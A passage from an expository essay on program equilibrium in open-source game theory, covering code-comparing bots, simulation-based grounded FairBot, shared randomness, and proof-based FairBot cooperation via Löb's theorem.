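Only player 1's program randomizes in this example. In other games the programs may need to randomize together. Suppose two programs compete for a file that only one of them can use. A program earns 1 if it takes the file and the other leaves it, and 0 otherwise. If a shared coin flip decides which program takes the file, each averages ½. With separate coins, they sometimes both take the file or both leave it, and the highest equal average they can get is ¼ each.

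*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes payoffs that are feasible with correlation from those that are feasible without it. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that are feasible without correlation. One of the paper's models gives every program the same sequence of random numbers as an extra input. Programs that compare code could use this sequence to decide which of them takes the file. If their texts match, program 1 takes it when the first number is below ½, and program 2 takes it otherwise.

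The players can also create a shared coin themselves if they may choose their programs at random, a possibility Tennenholtz left for later work. They agree on a program text with room for one digit, and each player secretly fills in 0 or 1 at random. Each program checks that the other text matches its own except for the digit, then adds the two digits. If the sum is even, program 1 takes the file, and if odd, program 2 does. A player who always writes 0 gains nothing, because the other player's digit still makes the sum odd half the time.

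In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared coin doesn't make any new average payoffs possible. If the coin selects mutual cooperation on heads and defection by player 1 alone on tails, the averages are 2.5 and 0.5, the same as when player 1's program tosses its own coin. Each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each player's move, so correlation between the moves doesn't change the averages. Cooper and colleagues call such games additively separable.

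### One extra space

All of this depends on the players submitting texts that match exactly. Renaming the variable t to s throughout the Python CliqueBot above, including in the template, produces another working CliqueBot. It cooperates with its own copies and defects against everything else, including the original. The original also defects against it, so both players get 0 instead of 2. Howard saw that adding some spaces to one line of his program, and to the matching DATA statement, would have the same effect. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's BASIC program and McAfee's formula would have defected against each other even with a suitable interpreter.

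When CliqueBot meets a program that doesn't match, its player misses the gains from cooperation but never gets a payoff of −1. To cooperate, though, the players have to coordinate on a text before the game. If each picked independently among ten equally likely versions, they would match one time in ten and get an average payoff of 0.2. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

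CliqueBot also defects needlessly against some programs that would cooperate with it. Nakayama shows that for any self-recognising program, there is another that cooperates with it and is met with defection. One example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is CliqueBot's and defects otherwise. CliqueBot defects against it and earns 3, while the other player gets −1. Nobody would submit the other program knowing this, so the 3 is not a real advantage for CliqueBot. A programmer who wanted mutual cooperation with CliqueBot could get it only by submitting exactly the same text.

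A program can be written to cooperate with more than exact copies of itself. It could remove spaces and comments and standardise variable names before it compares the texts, but this won't help if two programmers write the same test in different languages. It could also contain a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues find this brittle, since the programmer has to work out in advance which programs would cooperate in return, and all of the reasoning happens outside the program.

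Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of their code could differ. But it is difficult to find out which subroutine the opponent will use. If a program only checks that the right subroutine appears somewhere in the code, an opponent can include it without running it, just as a defector can fake a green beard.

### Why not compare behaviour?

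It would be better to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way, even if its source code differs, but no program can always tell whether two programs behave the same.

This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem: no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. Suppose a program H could. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that obtains its own text, runs H on that text and e's input, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "doesn't halt". H is wrong about e in both cases, so no such H exists.

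No program can always tell whether two others give the same output on every input. To see why, take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that ignores its opponent, runs M on w, and then outputs C. The new program behaves like CooperateBot if M halts on w, and otherwise never outputs anything. A program that could always tell whether the two behave the same could therefore determine whether M halts on w, which no program can do in general.

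The problem remains even if we exclude programs that run forever. A modified version of the new program runs M on w for only as many steps as there are characters in its opponent's code, then outputs D if M has halted and C otherwise. This version always halts, but it behaves like CooperateBot only if M never halts on w. If M does halt, the program defects against every opponent whose code is long enough.

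Rice's theorem generalizes this. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Cooper and colleagues face this limit when they need to know whether an opponent's move depends on its private random numbers. No program can always decide that, so their programs instead check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all.

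Nakayama's approach falls between comparing text and comparing behaviour. His program cooperates with every program that is "kin" to it, where kinship is a relation that a program can always check. He proves that such programs exist, so cooperation can extend beyond exact copies. But he also proves that none of them can recognise members of a different kin group, or decide in general whether an opponent is a kinship-recognising program.

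Still, a player only needs to know what the opponent will do in this game, not how it would behave against everyone. That question is also undecidable in general, as the program that runs M and then cooperates shows. But a program doesn't have to answer it for every opponent. It can cooperate when it finds out that the opponent will cooperate, and defect when it can't tell. The most direct way to find out is to run the opponent's code.

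## Can the programs simply run each other to see what happens?

The simplest program that runs its opponent's code just copies the resulting move:

```
CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

On the second line, CopyBot stands for the program's own source code, which it can rebuild as a quine does. CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, however their programmers wrote them. But it fails against another program that starts by running its opponent. Suppose A and B are both CopyBots:

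1. To compute A(B), A runs B on A's source code.
2. To compute B(A), B runs A on B's source code.
3. That is A(B) again, so A runs B on A's source code.

The third step repeats the first, with the same program and the same input, so the computation loops. On a real computer, the unfinished calls pile up until memory runs out. With unlimited memory, neither program ever outputs a move, and if the rules count that as defection, both players get 0. Barasz and colleagues give this regress as their reason for seeking an alternative to simulation.

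The loop occurs only if both programs simulate each other. Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview of February 2026 that CopyBot would be a good choice if player 1 had to publish a program first. Player 2 would then get 2 by submitting CooperateBot and 0 by submitting DefectBot. But when the players submit their programs simultaneously, both may submit CopyBot, which causes the loop.

### No program can predict every opponent

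A cleverer program might work out the opponent's move without running it step by step. That is possible for many opponents, but not for all of them. Suppose a program called Predict always halts and, given any program X and any opponent Y, correctly outputs X(Y). Anyone could then write this:

```
Contrary(opponent):
    if Predict(Contrary, opponent) == C: return D
    else: return C
```

If Predict outputs C, Contrary defects, and if Predict outputs D, Contrary cooperates. Predict is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. The halting problem is undecidable for a similar reason, but this argument doesn't depend on programs that run forever, because Contrary halts whenever Predict does.

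In *Decision Theories*, orthonormal concludes that a well-written predictor should output either a correct answer or "Unknown". If Predict outputs "Unknown" for Contrary, Contrary goes to its last line and cooperates, and Predict has made no mistake. An outside observer can see that Contrary will cooperate, but Predict can't output that answer without making it false.

The contradiction can also arise between two ordinary players. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails. The first player wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose two deterministic programs each predict the other perfectly and play to win. One of them must lose, but the loser would have foreseen the other's pick and chosen differently. Faster computers don't remove the contradiction. Neither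 does a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, because it can't, in general, predict other programs that use the same device. Binmore described this limit in the 1980s, writing that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly but can't do that and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

Randomness avoids the contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues define an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, even if that program also consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability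 one half, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answers are consistent with the oracle's definition.

Prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation, though. The same paper proves that players who consult the oracle and follow causal decision theory play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect.

The diagonal argument therefore rules out a program that predicts every other program, but it doesn't rule out two particular programs that predict each other correctly. In Matching Pennies, one player always benefits from making the other's prediction wrong. A program that copies its opponent doesn't benefit from this, and its only problem is the endless loop.

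### How to end the loop

A countdown can keep the programs from running each other forever. Let Copy0 be CooperateBot. Copy1 runs its opponent against Copy0 and copies the opponent's move, Copy2 does the same using Copy1, and so on. These programs always halt against each other, and two copies of Copy3 cooperate. But Copy3 can be exploited, because it only checks how its opponent plays against Copy2. An opponent that cooperates when it reads Copy2 and defects when it reads Copy3 gets Copy3 to cooperate and earns 3.

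The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries Copy1 in Python and gives a short program that beats Copy1 without referring to it by name. The program runs its opponent on an empty input and copies the result, or defects if the opponent crashes. CooperateBot ignores its input and outputs C, so the program cooperates with it and passes Copy1's test. Copy1 crashes on an empty input because it tries to run an opponent that isn't there, so the program defects in the real game. The post concludes that an opponent can detect any test that pits it against a naive program.

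A useful test therefore has to show the opponent exactly what it will see in the real game, and still come to an end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, achieves both by tossing a biased coin:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e: return C
    otherwise: return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies of the program meet, the first cooperates immediately with probability e and otherwise runs the second. The second makes its own random choice with the same odds, either cooperating or running the first again. The chance that none of the first n runs ends the chain is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain halts with probability 1. With e = 0.1, less than 1% of chains go past 44 runs.

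The average length of the chain, counting the real run, is 1/e. Call this average L. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − e another chain of average length L follows it, so L = 1 + (1 − e)L, which gives L = 1/e. With e = 0.1, the average is ten runs, one real and nine simulated.

The last run in the chain always outputs C, because a program that doesn't simulate its opponent cooperates. Each earlier run copies the output of the run it called, so the real program also outputs C. Two grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate, even though each has only a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other.

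### Why cooperating is the best reply

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p when it reads grounded FairBot's source code. Grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability e, and with probability 1 − e it copies a simulated run that cooperates with probability p. Its total chance of cooperating is e + (1 − e)p. With the payoffs used here, the opponent gains 3 when grounded FairBot cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so on average it earns

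3(e + (1 − e)p) − p = 3e + p(2 − 3e).

If e is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If e is exactly 2/3, every opponent earns 2. If e is above 2/3, the opponent does best by always defecting.

The same p describes the simulated run and the real one because both get the same source code as input. If the opponent randomizes, the simulated run uses the same probabilities as the real one. So two grounded FairBots with e below 2/3 are a program equilibrium. Oesterheld notes that the two programs can use different values of e, as long as both are from 0 to 2/3 and at least one is above 0. So even CopyBot, for which e is 0, reaches stable cooperation with a grounded partner.

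The choice of e involves a trade-off:

| e | Average number of runs against a copy | DefectBot's payoff | Grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| **0.1** | 10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| **0.5** | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Grounded FairBot is not quite unexploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A smaller e makes that rarer and the simulations longer.

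Grounded FairBot depends much less on the exact text of its opponent's code than CliqueBot does. Extra spaces, new variable names or a different programming language make no difference if grounded FairBot can run the code. It also cooperates with proof-searching programs such as FairBot. CliqueBot still defects against it, and CliqueBot's player earns 3e.

### Tit for Tat without the rounds

Grounded FairBot plays a single game much like Tit for Tat plays a repeated one. When it cooperates outright, it is like Tit for Tat in round one, with no earlier move to copy. When it simulates the opponent, it copies the simulated move as Tit for Tat would copy the opponent's previous move. In a chain of four runs, the innermost run corresponds to round 1 and the real move to round 4, but the first three rounds are only simulated.

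The matching repeated game ends after each round with probability e. Someone who always cooperates with Tit for Tat gets 2 per round for an average of 1/e rounds, or 2/e in total. Someone who always defects against it gets 3 in the first round and 0 after that. Cooperating is better if 2/e is more than 3, which again means e is below 2/3. Multiplying both totals by e gives 2 and 3e, the payoffs in the program game.

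Oesterheld applies the same construction to other two-player games and to other strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability e, and otherwise simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. He proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, such as a limit on how far an opponent can get ahead. For example, a constant defector gets 4 points ahead of Tit for Tat in round one and no further, and DefectBot's average lead over grounded FairBot is 4e.

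Other well-known strategies need more information. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it needs both players' last moves. Grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it needs the whole history. A program that imitated either strategy would have to run several simulations, each of which might start several more.

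### Why simulations multiply with three players

Games with more than two players have the same problem. Suppose three programs each cooperate outright with probability e and otherwise simulate both others. Each run then starts 2(1 − e) new ones on average. With e = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the expected number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth.

Cooper and colleagues show that such a program may never halt. Let h be the probability that it does. It halts if it cooperates outright, or if both of its simulations halt, so

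h = e + (1 − e)h².

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = e/(1 − e), and the second is correct when e is below ½. With e = 0.1, the program halts only one time in nine. An e above ½ would stop the growth, but the programs would then cooperate blindly more than half the time.

Simulating one other program is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the same paper, each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. If each program simulates one of the others at random and copies its move, cooperation is stable for e up to 1/3. This works because a program that defects punishes both of the others, so there is no need to identify who defected first.

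In another of the paper's games, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can punish one of them by moving 3 from that player to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, that single simulation doesn't show whether player 2 started it or is punishing player 3. Punishing the wrong player rewards the one who started it.

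### Giving everyone the same random numbers

The tree of simulations grows too large because each branch draws its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below e, a program makes its opening move without simulating any others. Otherwise it deletes the first number and runs all the programs on the shortened list.

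Suppose e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The real programs read 0.62, which is above e, so they run simulations on a list that begins with 0.35. Those run further simulations on a list that begins with 0.04, which is below e, so all the branches stop there and every program makes its opening move. A program can also delete two numbers at once to see what happened two rounds earlier, so it can reconstruct the whole history and use strategies like grim trigger.

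The programs now halt with probability 1, but they repeat many of the same calls. With three players and ten simulated rounds, each real program makes 4¹⁰ − 1 calls, just over a million, but only 30 of them are distinct, one for each program in each round. If the computer stores the result of each call and reuses it, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/e. Without this storage, the average running time is infinite when e is small, even though each run still ends with probability 1.

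With a shared list, simulation can support nearly every outcome that comparing code can. A program equilibrium of this kind can produce any payoffs that the players could reach with correlated moves, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax value and e is small enough.

Programs may also have private random numbers, and the construction treats using them as a possible deviation. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a player who has to choose a password. If the password comes from the shared list, the other players can work it out, so the equilibrium has to deter them from logging in by punishing anyone who does.

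Filan also worried that the players would have to agree on which random numbers to use and how to use them. Oesterheld agreed that this is a drawback. If the programs use different values of e, they still halt, at the latest when the list reaches a number below all of those values, but they no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game.

### What private random numbers can't do

Without a shared list, each program has to run its simulations on its own private numbers. One program's simulations are then consistent with each other, but they don't match another program's simulations or the real game. One program may find a defection and punish it while another finds nothing wrong.

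Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others do nothing, the defector gets 14 and the others get 0. If at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. The threat of two lawyers can deter a pirate from defecting, since the defector would then get 9 instead of 10. With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation.

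With private numbers, suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, using a part of the random list that stays the same in all of one program's simulations. Each of the other pirates then detects the defection with probability ¾, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. They both hire lawyers with probability 9/16. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating. The average is

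(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75,

which is better than 10. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

More elaborate simulations don't solve the problem. The paper proves that without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates, as long as they don't punish by running forever. The depth of a program's simulations varies at random, and a program can be written to defect only when that depth reaches some level. Another program detects this only if its own simulations go at least one level deeper. To deter pirate 1 from defecting in this way, pirate 2 must go one level deeper at least three quarters of the time, and to deter pirate 2, pirate 1 must go one level deeper still, just as often. The programs can't meet this requirement at every level, because a program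 that halts has only a small chance of going very deep. Comparing source code can sustain cooperation here, so simulation with private random numbers can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

The limitation does not apply to additively separable games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, the programs can support any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, simulation can support the unequal split of 2.5 and 0.5. The game in which player 1 moves 3 from one player to another is also additively separable, and cooperation in it is stable if e is below 1/6.

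Sometimes it helps if only one program simulates the other. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep the $6 or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that ignores its input, and player 1's program runs it once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps the $6 with probability q, player 2 earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. Keeping it a quarter of the time earns $2.25, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program instead runs two simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2's average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. Player 2 then does best by always returning $4, and no loop can arise because player 2's program doesn't run player 1's. It is still an open question exactly which equilibria such mixed arrangements can reach.

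### Is all this simulation wasteful?

Filan objected that two grounded FairBots with a small e go back and forth for a long time only to reach the obvious result, while proof-searching programs need a fixed amount of work to find a proof. Oesterheld largely agreed, but thought that a good compiler, the software that turns source code into something a computer can run, could avoid most of the waste. When two grounded FairBots meet, the compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random without making the calls. It could even detect that every chain starts with C and only copies it, and output C immediately. That requires some proving, but much less than a general search for proofs.

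*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a similar shortcut. Its program edits the opponent's code, replacing every call that simulates the program itself with C, and checks whether the edited code can still output D. Grounded FairBot passes because both of its lines output C after the edit. But the program's own copy never makes such a call, so the edit changes nothing, the copy can still output D, and the two copies defect against each other.

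Time limits cause a different problem. The post describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then, even if the opponent would have cooperated. A commenter on the post suggested giving each program a budget of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to its simulations. That would end every loop, but a program that could see its remaining budget might be able to tell a simulation from the real game, as with the countdown.

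Simulation has a major practical advantage over proof. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but a program can still run one and see what it does.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, although its player would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues criticize proof-based FairBot for the same reason. In the interview, Filan pointed out that most things in the world aren't strategic, and that it would be odd to cooperate with a water bottle.

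Oesterheld gave two answers. First, a player may have submitted CooperateBot as part of a plan. Suppose a player chooses at random among the countdown programs described earlier, submitting Copy0 with probability 0.1, Copy1 with probability 0.09, Copy2 with probability 0.081 and so on. Copy0 is CooperateBot, and Copy1 tests its opponents by running them against Copy0. A program that defects only against Copy0 gains you 1 in the 10% of games where you really face Copy0 but loses you 3 in the 9% where you face Copy1, for an average loss of 0.17 per game.

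This answer depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld would expect such a scheme from someone who knows the research. But he guessed that in an open tournament perhaps 30% of the entries would not work as intended, and there he would mostly try to exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally. He also noted that Tit for Tat cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it a reasonable strategy. However, a player in a repeated game can try defecting in round 20 to see what happens, which a program that plays only once can't do.

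His second answer was that the problem is hard to fix. Ideally, a program would find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. But to simulate this, it has to give the opponent specific source code to read, and it isn't clear what code would represent "this program, except that it defects". DefectBot is the obvious stand-in, but an opponent may treat it differently because it is a different program.

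Even this rough test causes trouble when programs toss coins. Suppose we change grounded FairBot so that, when it doesn't cooperate outright, it cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. A copy of the new program fails the second test with probability e, because it sometimes cooperates outright with DefectBot. If c is the chance that the program cooperates with its copy, then

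c = e + (1 − e)²c,

so c = 1/(2 − e). With e = 0.1, the two copies cooperate only about 53% of the time each. At each step, the chance of stopping with a C is about the same as the chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm turns every later move in the chain into a D. Repeating the DefectBot test and allowing for an occasional C would make false alarms rarer, but it would take more simulations.

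## How can two programs that each wait for a proof of cooperation both cooperate?

A program can look for a proof of what its opponent will do instead of running the opponent. When two such programs meet, each seems to need the other's answer first, as two CopyBots do, but they don't get stuck, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### A program that looks for a proof about itself

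Vladimir Slepnev posed the basic puzzle in 2010, writing as Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*. A simple version has only one program and no opponent:

```
Puzzle():
    for each proof up to some enormous length:
        if it proves "Puzzle() == 1": return 1
    return 0
```

The program can refer to itself, as a quine does. Returning 1 and returning 0 both look consistent. If there is a short enough proof that the program returns 1, it finds the proof and returns 1, as proved. If there is no such proof, it returns 0.

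The program returns 1, provided the length limit is large enough. The answer might seem to be 0, because proving that the program returns 1 would apparently require proving that it finds a proof, which means proving that it finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on without end.

FairBot raises the same question for two players:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent(FairBot) == C": return C
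    else: return D
```

FairBot has no limit on proof length, so a real computer could search forever without returning a move. For now, we can treat FairBot as a rule that cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. DupocBot(k) always halts because it only searches proofs up to length k, and it also cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, and it defects against DefectBot. It is harder to work out what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can get its proof and both defect.

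Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty this question at several talks, with DupocBot in place of FairBot. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect. Most of those who guessed wrong based their answer on the endless regress. Others tried to reason up from smaller values of k, as one might with a repeated game, but DupocBot(k) doesn't depend on what any version with a smaller k does.

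### What Peano Arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Proofs have code numbers too, so Peano Arithmetic (PA) can express statements about them. The statement □P means that some number encodes a proof of P. The argument for cooperation relies on only three facts about □, called the derivability conditions, in which → means "if … then".

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 1** | If PA proves P, then PA proves □P | If there is a proof of P, PA can prove that there is one |
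| **Condition 2** | PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | If "if P, then Q" and P both have proofs, so does Q |
| **Condition 3** | PA proves □P → □□P | If P has a proof, then "P has a proof" has one too |

Condition 1 holds because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation. Condition 2 holds because joining the two proofs and adding a line that draws the conclusion gives a proof of that conclusion. Condition 3 is condition 1 stated and proved within PA.

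Two similar principles are missing from the table. PA doesn't prove P → □P for every P, since some true statements have no proof. More surprisingly, it doesn't prove □P → P for every P either, even though everything it proves is true. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains why. The axioms of PA hold for the whole numbers, but they also hold in structures with extra, infinitely large "numbers", and one of these might encode a "proof" with infinitely many steps. In such a structure, □P can hold even if P has no real proof.

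So for which statements can PA prove □P → P? It can certainly do so if it proves P, because then P follows whether or not anything else holds. Löb's theorem adds that there are no other cases:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* introduces the proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then if X is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed X is true, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

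Löb's proof replaces the joke argument's "is true" with "has a proof", written □. In the joke argument, X always follows from "X is true", but PA doesn't in general prove □X → X. Löb's proof needs this step only once, for P, and the premise □P → P allows it.

Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then it also proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | S ↔ (□S → P) | The diagonal lemma provides this S, which amounts to "if I have a proof, then P". |
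| **2** | S → (□S → P) | This is one direction of line 1. |
| **3** | □(S → (□S → P)) | PA has proved line 2, so by condition 1 it proves that line 2 has a proof. |
| **4** | □S → □(□S → P) | Condition 2 splits the box in line 3. |
| **5** | □S → (□□S → □P) | Condition 2 splits the second box in line 4. |
| **6** | □S → □□S | This is condition 3. |
| **7** | □S → □P | Line 6 supplies the □□S that line 5 asks for. |
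| **8** | □P → P | This is the premise. |
| **9** | □S → P | Lines 7 and 8 combine. |
| **10** | S | Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so S follows. |
| **11** | □S | PA has just proved S, so condition 1 applies. |
| **12** | P | Lines 9 and 11 give P. |

The first seven lines hold for any statement P, however absurd, and the premise comes in only at line 8. Line 11 is easy to misuse. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* has a puzzle that turns on it, in which the theorem seems to prove that 2 = 1. The argument in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* runs as follows:

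1. Löb's theorem gives us C whenever we have □C → C.
2. In ordinary logic, if assuming H lets us derive F, then "if H, then F" is a theorem. So (□C → C) → C is a theorem.
3. If C has no proof, then □C → C is true, because its "if" part is false. So every statement without a proof is true.
4. There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

The mistake is in step 2. If we only assume □C → C, line 10 gives us S only under that assumption. PA has not proved S outright, so condition 1 doesn't let us write line 11. Löb's theorem requires □C → C to be proved, not just true.

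### Two sentences about themselves

For Gödel's sentence G, PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬ means "not". If PA proved G, it would prove □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So G has no proof, and G is true because it states that it has no proof.

Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Löb answered the question three years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry. One direction of the equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. H is therefore both provable and true, although the equivalence alone might seem to allow it to be false and unprovable, as with the puzzle program.

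Löb's theorem also yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that PA can't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is.

### FairBot against FairBot

Let P be the statement "FairBot(FairBot) = C". By FairBot's definition, if P has a proof, FairBot cooperates with its copy. This follows directly from the code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. The proof FairBot searches for therefore exists, and both copies cooperate and each get 2. The same argument shows that Slepnev's puzzle program returns 1.

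PA usually can't prove □P → P because it can't prove that whatever it proves is true. Here it can prove the implication without assuming its own reliability, because the programs are written to cooperate when there is a proof of cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues, who credit this result to Slepnev, call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two programs are the same. Suppose two programmers write FairBots F and G in different languages. Let A be "F(G) = C" and B be "G(F) = C". Then PA proves the following:

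1. □B → A, because F cooperates if there is a proof that G does.
2. □A → B, because G cooperates if there is a proof that F does.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the previous three lines.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem applied to the whole statement "A and B".

So both proofs exist, and F and G cooperate. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot only needs to prove what the other program does, and it can do so however that program's code is written.

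The two programs can use different proof systems. If each system contains PA, both programs accept any proof in PA, so the argument still holds. Barasz and colleagues point out that this works even when the systems contradict each other. If F's system adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and G's adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the two FairBots still cooperate because neither needs its extra axiom.

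In Slepnev's original two-player puzzle, each program cooperates if it finds a proof that both programs will make the same move, and otherwise defects. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's. If PA proves that the moves match, it also proves that the program will find such a proof and cooperate, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, then proving that the moves match only requires proving that the program itself cooperates, and Löb's theorem provides that proof.

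When this program plays DefectBot, both defect, so their moves match, but PA can't prove that they match. If PA could prove it, the program would find the proof and cooperate, and the moves would differ.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

The proof that FairBot never cooperates with a defector is short:

1. Suppose FairBot cooperates with some opponent X.
2. Then PA proves that X(FairBot) = C.
3. PA is sound, so X(FairBot) = C is true.
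4. So X cooperates too.

Only step 3 relies on soundness, because it moves from what PA proves to what actually happens. The argument that two FairBots cooperate doesn't need soundness, because FairBot's rule makes it cooperate once a proof of cooperation exists. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and FairBot would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot.

The FairBot whose system has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The false axiom implies that this opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates. But PA does not prove 0 = 1, so the opponent defects and earns 3.

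FairBot is unexploitable, so no program can earn more than 2 against it. Two FairBots earn 2 each, so they form a program equilibrium.

PA can't even prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. We can conclude that FairBot defects only by assuming that PA is consistent.

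FairBot isn't the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes one that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Let P now be the statement that this program cooperates with its copy. If P has a proof, then □P has one by condition 3, so the program cooperates. That gives □P → P, so P follows by Löb's theorem. The program is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, except that the argument uses soundness twice.

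### Does one program have to trust the other first?

Neither FairBot cooperates before it has assurance that the other will, though people sometimes suppose that one of them must. If a FairBot finds no proof that the other will cooperate, it defects. Grounded FairBot, however, occasionally does something like cooperating without assurance.

Neither FairBot has to wait for the other to finish, because each searches for a proof of what the other will do. A CopyBot, by contrast, can't answer until its opponent's run has ended. A proof can establish what a program outputs without running it, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding every pair. The layers of "has a proof" don't have to be written out one by one, because S refers to its own provability and □S → □□S, in line 6 of Löb's proof, adds another layer in a single step. Both FairBots can find the same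 finite proof by searching independently.

### Is the argument circular?

The argument is not circular, because it assumes only that the FairBots cooperate *if* there is a proof that they do, not that they cooperate. Anyone can confirm this assumption from the code, and none of the argument's twelve lines relies on a later one. The self-reference is in the programs and in the sentence S, and the diagonal lemma shows that such sentences exist.

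Critch and colleagues describe a shorter argument that looks circular: "This proof is a proof of P. Therefore □P. But □P → P. Therefore P." They conjecture that Löb's theorem has a proof of this form, which refers to itself as a whole and needs no separate sentence S.

They also imagine two institutions using such an argument. Each has inspected the other's rules and staff, and each has a policy of cooperating once it is sure that the other will. They sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. If the document works, it is because both sides can read it and see that the prediction triggers the policies that make it true. The document isn't a contract and adds no penalties.

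### Would any self-fulfilling prediction do?

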